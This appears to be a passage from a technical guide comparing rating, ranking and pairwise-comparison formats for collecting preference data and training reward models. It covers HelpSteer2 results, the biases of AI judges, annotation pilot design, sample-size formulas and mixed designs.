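In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses on the five attributes described earlier, then chose the better one and graded the strength of their preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Helpfulness scores differed by one point in 58% of cases where the average preference was "slightly better", and by three or four points in 93% of cases where it was "much better".

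Equal scores still concealed preferences. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score, the annotators favoured one response overall. The percentages published with the dataset also make it possible to work out how often each format named a winner, and to compare this with the crowdworkers' judgements of Alpaca:

| | Alpaca responses | HelpSteer2 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither format names a winner | 13.3% | 14.6% |
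| Only one format names a winner | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Both formats name a winner | 41.5% | 65.8% |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* doesn't say how many of the 65.8% were reversals, but with a correlation of 0.90 there can't have been many.

Both projects pooled several annotators in each format, so pooling alone can't explain the gap. The most obvious difference is that the HelpSteer2 annotators rated and compared in one sitting. Someone who has just given one response a 4 for helpfulness and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the one rated 2. If that person misses an error or prefers long answers, this affects their ratings and comparisons in the same way. The second response did better in both formats, winning 41.6% of comparisons against 36.5% for the first, and getting the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% against 33.9%. Better models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators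 may have favoured whatever they had read last. Either way, this raises the agreement between formats. The correlation of 0.90 therefore probably overstates how well ratings would predict comparisons collected from other people.

The two studies also measured agreement differently. One used a correlation, which falls only a little for a near miss, such as a slight preference between responses with equal scores. Bansal and colleagues counted every such case as a disagreement.

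Finally, the HelpSteer2 developers removed outliers. For each pair, they kept the three most similar preferences and discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then dropped the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

The developers present the higher figures as evidence of reliable data, but removing disagreement raises kappa whatever the cause of the disagreement. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will always agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce a kappa of 1 from random answers. HelpSteer2 is a less extreme case, because its scale has six grades and some pairs had only three annotators. The original 0.489 is still a better measure of how much people agreed.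 Filtering may well make the labels better for training, but a developer should report kappa before and after filtering.

### Reward models trained on each format

HelpSteer2 has ratings and choices for the same responses, so its developers could compare reward models trained on each. All the models in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
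| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength grades | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices without grades | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Choices with written reasons | 88.1 |

The developers raised the best score to 94.1 by exaggerating the changes that the last stage of training made to the model. The resulting model topped the public leaderboard in October 2024, though later reward models have scored higher.

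*HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including strength. The results fit this conclusion, since 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively equal when each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Choices without strength grades did somewhat worse. The paper also reports that pairs made from ratings trained comparatively weak Bradley-Terry models in early experiments, but it gives no figures. A developer who already has ratings should therefore try training on them directly before converting them to pairs.

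The comparison is unusually well controlled, with the same prompts, responses and annotators for both formats. It still leaves some differences:

- The choice models trained on 6,766 pairs, after the developers had removed those with no clear preference. The rating models could also learn from responses that annotators had scored equally.
- The best model used both sets of labels. Its advantage may come from having more labels, and not from anything special about combining two formats.
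- Annotators chose only after scoring five attributes, so they had probably read more carefully than people who are asked only for a choice.
- The developers didn't match the formats for cost. A project that collected only choices could have covered more prompts in the same time.

The model trained on written reasons did worst. It wrote a comparison of two responses before naming the better one, and scored about two points lower than a version that named the winner without giving reasons, which scored 90.0. The developers suggest that judging two responses together is harder than scoring each separately, and caution that their reasons were free-form and covered only about 6,600 pairs. In Ye and Benton's experiments, described earlier, training a judge on critiques worked well, but a language model had written those critiques.

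### Asking AI judges for scores or comparisons

An AI judge can score and compare the same responses in separate requests, so its scores can't influence its choices, as a person's might. The two main experiments of this kind seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge passages that answered search queries. They took passages that people had given different relevance grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, and checked whether the AI judge put them in the same order. They asked for each comparison twice, with the passages swapped, and counted a changed answer as a tie. Comparisons still produced fewer ties and fewer disagreements with people than graded scores did. The human labels were grades, so comparisons did not benefit from sharing their format.

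Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a response can win by sounding better without being better. Their judges were two small and two larger open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers took pairs the judges had already compared and rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, complicated or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses and in about 9% when they scored each one from 1 to 7. The larger judges were not clearly more resistant.

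In another test, software confirmed that both responses in each pair followed every formatting instruction, and the judges were told to assess nothing else. When rating the responses, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When comparing them, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although their prompt offered that option.

The scores may seem stable partly because they are coarse. A judge that gave every response a 7 would tie every pair and never change its preference, but would be useless for training. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested pairs with a real difference, in which one response broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. When neither response's tone was changed, the larger judges could usually identify the better one by either scoring or comparing. When the worse response sounded assertive, their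 comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while their scores stayed about as accurate as before. This accuracy is stronger evidence for scores than their stability, at least when the criterion is as clear as a formatting rule.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues also ranked six older models by having Llama 3.3 70B judge their responses, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the comparison-based ranking and less in the score-based one. But before any change, the score-based ranking had put GPT-4, the most capable of the six, among the lowest three.

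The two experiments are compatible if a side-by-side view makes AI judges more sensitive to every difference. That sensitivity helps when responses differ in relevance, as the search passages did, but hurts when they are equally good and differ in tone. Pairs sampled from a single model will often differ in tone this way, so scoring their responses separately may be safer, although many pairs will tie. The judges in both experiments are now old, so a developer should repeat the test with the current judge, rewriting some losing responses in a more confident tone and others in a neutral tone. The neutral rewrites would show how many preferences change because of new wording alone.

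Relative formats can also disagree with each other. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rank three responses, then replaced one of them and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. For the 8B model, the figures were 10.5% and 17.0%. Under the Plackett-Luce model, such a replacement does not affect how the other two compare. A dataset that combines rankings with separate comparisons will therefore contain some contradictory labels, even if a single judge provided them all.

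## Testing formats in a pilot before collecting the data

Most published comparisons of formats used material unlike a developer's own, and many used models that are now old. Developers should therefore run a pilot before paying for a full dataset. The pilot should compare two or three formats on the same prompts, with the same pool of annotators and equal spending on each format.

### Setting up the comparison

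The developer first writes down what the data will be used for and what result would decide the format. For example, a developer who needs pairs for DPO might plan to use forced choices and switch to rankings only if the model trained on rankings wins at least 55% of comparisons against the model trained on forced choices. Without such a rule, the developer may be tempted to calculate ten measures afterwards and pick the one that favours the format everybody liked.

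Two or three formats are enough for a pilot, because each needs its own annotations. They can include versions of one format that take less work. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest several for their highlighting task, such as showing one response instead of two, asking only for the one or two passages the annotator feels most strongly about, or leaving out the reasons.

Every format should use the same prompts and responses, in the same proportions as the planned dataset, and software should assign formats to annotators at random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of skipping these steps. Two companies supplied annotators for its roughly 40,000 pairs, and everyone used the same strength grades. One company handled general, science and coding prompts, and its grades cluster around "better" for one response or the other. The other handled multilingual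 prompts, and its grades cluster around zero. The first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. The data can't show which, because the companies worked on different prompts. A pilot that gave each company its own format would likewise mix the effect of the format with the effect of the company.

With two formats, the developer can divide the prompts into two sets, X and Y, and the annotators into four groups:

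| Group | First half of the work | Second half of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced choice on X | Ratings on Y |
| 2 | Ratings on X | Forced choice on Y |
| 3 | Forced choice on Y | Ratings on X |
| 4 | Ratings on Y | Forced choice on X |

Each format comes first equally often, and no annotator sees the same response twice except in deliberate repeats. Two groups judge each prompt in each format, so one annotator per group is enough to measure agreement.

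### Repeats and times

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each expert judged 30 pairs of paintings twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and rated ten paintings twice. The experts gave the same answer both times on 78.3% to 93.3% of the repeated pairs. Thirty repeats are too few to assess one annotator, since someone who truly repeats their answer 85% of the time could easily score from 72% to 98%. But 15 annotators with 30 repeats each give a margin of error of about three points for the format as a whole.

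Software should log the time for each question separately. Breaks distort averages, so CH-Wang and colleagues left out times more than 1.5 times the interquartile range from the median. Excluding them makes sense for judging how hard a typical item is, but the developer has to pay for the slow items too. In the painting study, each expert's median time was between 21 and 28 seconds per pair, below the average of about 42 seconds given earlier. A developer who budgeted 25 seconds per pair would run out of money after about 60% of the pairs.

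### Training and evaluation

Each format should get the same number of annotator hours, even if the number of labels differs. Under the time model used earlier, 100 hours produce 2,666 separate forced choices, or 727 rankings of four responses if annotators re-read half of each response they return to. The rankings yield 4,362 implied pairs, 64% more than the forced choices, but those pairs are correlated, so they contain only about as much information as 2,760 separate choices.

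Each format also needs a training method that suits it. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* experiments described earlier, a reward model trained with margins scored 91.5 on RewardBench, no better than the model that ignored the grades. A developer who had tried only margins, and not weights, would have concluded that helpfulness ratings beat graded choices by 1.5 points instead of 0.3. The developer should choose each method on validation prompts, keep the test prompts for the final comparison, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

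The final evaluation should use new prompts and at least two formats, because Bansal and colleagues found that evaluating in one format tends to favour the reward model trained on it. Public benchmarks are a weaker test. Wang and colleagues report that in RewardBench's maths problems, the correct responses put the answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well on them without checking the maths. Some of the benchmark's labels also came from GPT-4, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

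### Comparisons that mislead

Raw agreement depends on how many answers the annotator can give. Two annotators who answer at random agree 50% of the time with two options and 33% with three, if they use each option equally often. Agreement of 70% on forced choices therefore gives the same kappa, 0.40, as agreement of 60% when ties are allowed. If annotators rarely choose ties, chance agreement is higher than 33%, so the developer should calculate it from the actual answers.

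In the painting study, an extreme case, all five experts gave identical scores to only 5.7% of paintings, but unanimous agreement rose to the 28.7% reported earlier when the researchers converted the scores into preferences on pairs. The researchers warn against comparing the 5.7% with the figure for direct comparisons, because experts had five possible scores for a painting and three possible answers for a pair.

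Kappa corrects for chance agreement but falls when answers vary little, as with HelpSteer2's coherence scores. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, but two annotators' grades typically differed by about 0.9 of a step in both groups. The multilingual grades were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04, which lowers kappa. The 0.9 figure is estimated from the kappas and standard deviations, and is approximate because the published standard deviations are for averaged grades. A pilot should report the typical difference between annotators' grades as well as kappa.

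Filtering also raises agreement, as it did in HelpSteer2, partly by removing hard items. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of 50 easy pairs and on half of 50 hard ones, for 70% overall. If the developer removes 40 of the hard pairs, agreement rises to 83%, although the annotators' judgments haven't changed. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference as a whole was also measured after filtering, so we can't tell from it how much strict recruitment and quality control contributed. A tie button has a similar effect if the developer drops the ties, because the annotators then remove the hard pairs by marking them as ties. A fair comparison includes every item the annotators received.

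Counting implied pairs makes rankings and revisions look better than they are. *EditScore* (2025), a project on reward models for image editing, reports 3,072 preference pairs. Two annotators discussed five edited images at a time until they agreed on a ranking. A ranking of five gives at most ten pairs, so as few as 308 rankings could have produced the full set. CH-Wang and colleagues themselves caution against simply counting pairs.

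Comparing formats per annotator can also hide differences in annotation time. In the painting study, rankings based on one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with those based on the whole panel's comparisons. For ratings, one expert reached 0.791 and three experts reached 0.910. The paper concludes that comparisons give a more stable signal per annotator. However, one expert's comparisons took about 7.2 hours, while three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total. Per hour, the ratings look better, although the test favours three experts over one because they make up more of the five-person panel they are compared with.

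### How many items the pilot needs

Suppose annotators agree on 60% of items in one format and 65% in the other, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the formats use independent items, each needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

Measuring agreement takes two judgements per item. At 135 seconds each, that is about 110 hours per format.

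Using the same items in both formats reduces the number of items needed, because items that are hard in one format are usually hard in the other. If annotators agree on 51% of items in both formats, on 9% only in the first and on 14% only in the second, about 730 items are enough to reliably detect the 5-point difference. With a separate set of 200 items for each format, the pilot would reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. A pilot that small can reveal confusing instructions or a very slow interface, but it can't distinguish two reasonably good formats by their agreement rates.

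To compare the finished models, the developer can use a version of the vote formula given earlier for forced choices. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, writes it in terms of the margin δ, the win rate minus 0.5. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the required number of votes is

n ≈ 2.63 / δ².

Detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 1,050 votes. These votes compare only the two models as trained, so another training run could still change the winner.

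Lee recommends estimating the win margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In his worked example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 points. The true win rate could plausibly be 70%, which would require only about 66 votes, or below 50%, which would mean the other model is better. A small pilot can identify a very large difference, but for smaller ones, the developer should plan for enough votes to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision.

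The study also calculates how many votes real comparisons would need. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena, the median margin was 0.32, which needs 26 votes. The six pairs with margins of 0.10 or less had a median margin of 0.072 and needed about 500 votes. Two versions of one model trained on different feedback formats will probably resemble these closer pairs.

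Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of allocating votes does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. A developer therefore gains little by searching for especially revealing prompts, unless a few types account for most of the difference. Lee also advises developers with small budgets to use curated prompts, saying they produce larger margins, but in his own table the median margin is slightly smaller on the curated benchmark MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321).

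### What discarded ties do to the estimate

Lee drops ties and describes the resulting vote counts as a best case. Ties made up 11.4% of the votes for the median pair of Arena models, but 21.1% when the margin was 0.10 or less. Dropping ties therefore removes the largest share of votes from the most closely matched models, which already need the most votes.

Dropping ties makes the lead look larger. If one model wins 45 prompts, loses 35 and ties on 20, it wins 56% of the decisive votes but does better on only 45% of the prompts. When Lee counted each tie as half a win for each model, the margin at the tenth percentile fell from 0.133 to 0.105. By his formula, the required number of votes then rises from about 150 to about 240. (The paper gives 186 and 300, which don't follow from the formula.)

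That increase is too large, because the formula is meant for votes that are all full wins or losses, and half-wins vary less. The main drawback of ties is that annotators spend time on pairs that then don't count. If 21% of judgements are ties, 1,050 decisive votes require about 1,330 judgements.

### Mixed designs

Instead of choosing one format, a developer can collect comparisons for every item and ratings for a sample. The ratings then serve as anchors, as in the painting study, which converted fitted rewards r into scores from 1 to 5 with the formula

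score = 1 + 4 · σ(a · r + b),

choosing a and b to match the rated anchors. Suppose annotators compare all four autumn-leaves responses but rate only A and D, which average 4.5 and 1.5. Then a is 1.95, b is −1.95, and B and C get scores of 3.9 and 3.7 without anyone rating them. To put different prompts on the same scale, the developer should have at least one response to each prompt rated.

Another mixed design asks annotators to compare responses and then edit the winner, as Meta did for Llama 3. Annotators who know that an edit will follow might choose whichever response is easier to fix. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, uses an interface that partly addresses this kind of problem. Listeners choose between two recordings overall, and the software locks their answer before showing them six questions about separate qualities.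 The lock stops the detailed questions from changing the overall choice, but the choice may still influence the detailed answers. Annotators also soon learn what comes next, but they have less reason to plan for an edit if the software requests one on only a random fifth of items, after the choice. This also leaves fewer edits to pay for.

### Combining ratings and comparisons in one model

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, estimate one set of scores from both kinds of answer. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, θ₀, separates good from bad. In the simplest case, where raters give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, this amounts to

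P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A gets a thumbs-up) = σ(r(A) − θ₀).

If θ₀ is 1, A gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time and D 27% of the time. The model learns θ₀ from the data but uses one value for all ratings, so a developer whose annotators differ in strictness would need to use a separate θ₀ for each annotator.

The researchers tested the model on simulated judgements of 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same, the pairs were random and every item mattered equally, mixing the formats didn't help, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The mix did best when the researchers changed several assumptions together: comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, accuracy on the top items counted far more, a few items had extreme scores, and the simulation collected ratings first and used them to select promising items for comparison.

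In the most striking case, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mix. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget. But that budget would pay for 100,000 ratings of 100 items, and the researchers acknowledge that repeatedly asking one person for independent ratings of the same item is unrealistic. The accuracy measure would also depend almost entirely on one item, because with scores drawn as the paper describes, the best item would typically count over a million times as much as the second-best. Using cheap ratings to find the responses worth comparing is still sensible, but these simulations are weak evidence of how much it would help with language models.

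To split a budget, the researchers assign a share p to comparisons:

comparisons = p × budget / cost of one comparison

ratings = (1 − p) × budget / cost of one rating.

In the earlier time model, a rating takes 75 seconds and a separate comparison takes 135. A developer with 100 annotator hours could therefore collect:

| Share of time for comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 0 |
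| Half | 2,400 | 1,333 |
| All | 0 | 2,666 |

With an even split, annotators can rate all four responses to 600 prompts and make two comparisons per prompt, with 133 comparisons left over for repeats. For the autumn-leaves prompt, D would probably rank last in the ratings, so the developer could use the two comparisons for A against B and B against C.

A comparison here takes only 1.8 times as long as a rating, well below the ratios in the successful simulations, so using ratings saves less time. If the same annotator makes the two comparisons immediately after rating, and remembers the responses, each comparison adds only 15 seconds. The 100 hours then cover 1,090 prompts instead of 600, but the choices will partly repeat the ratings, as they probably did in HelpSteer2. The developer can include both versions in the pilot as separate formats to find out which trains the better model.
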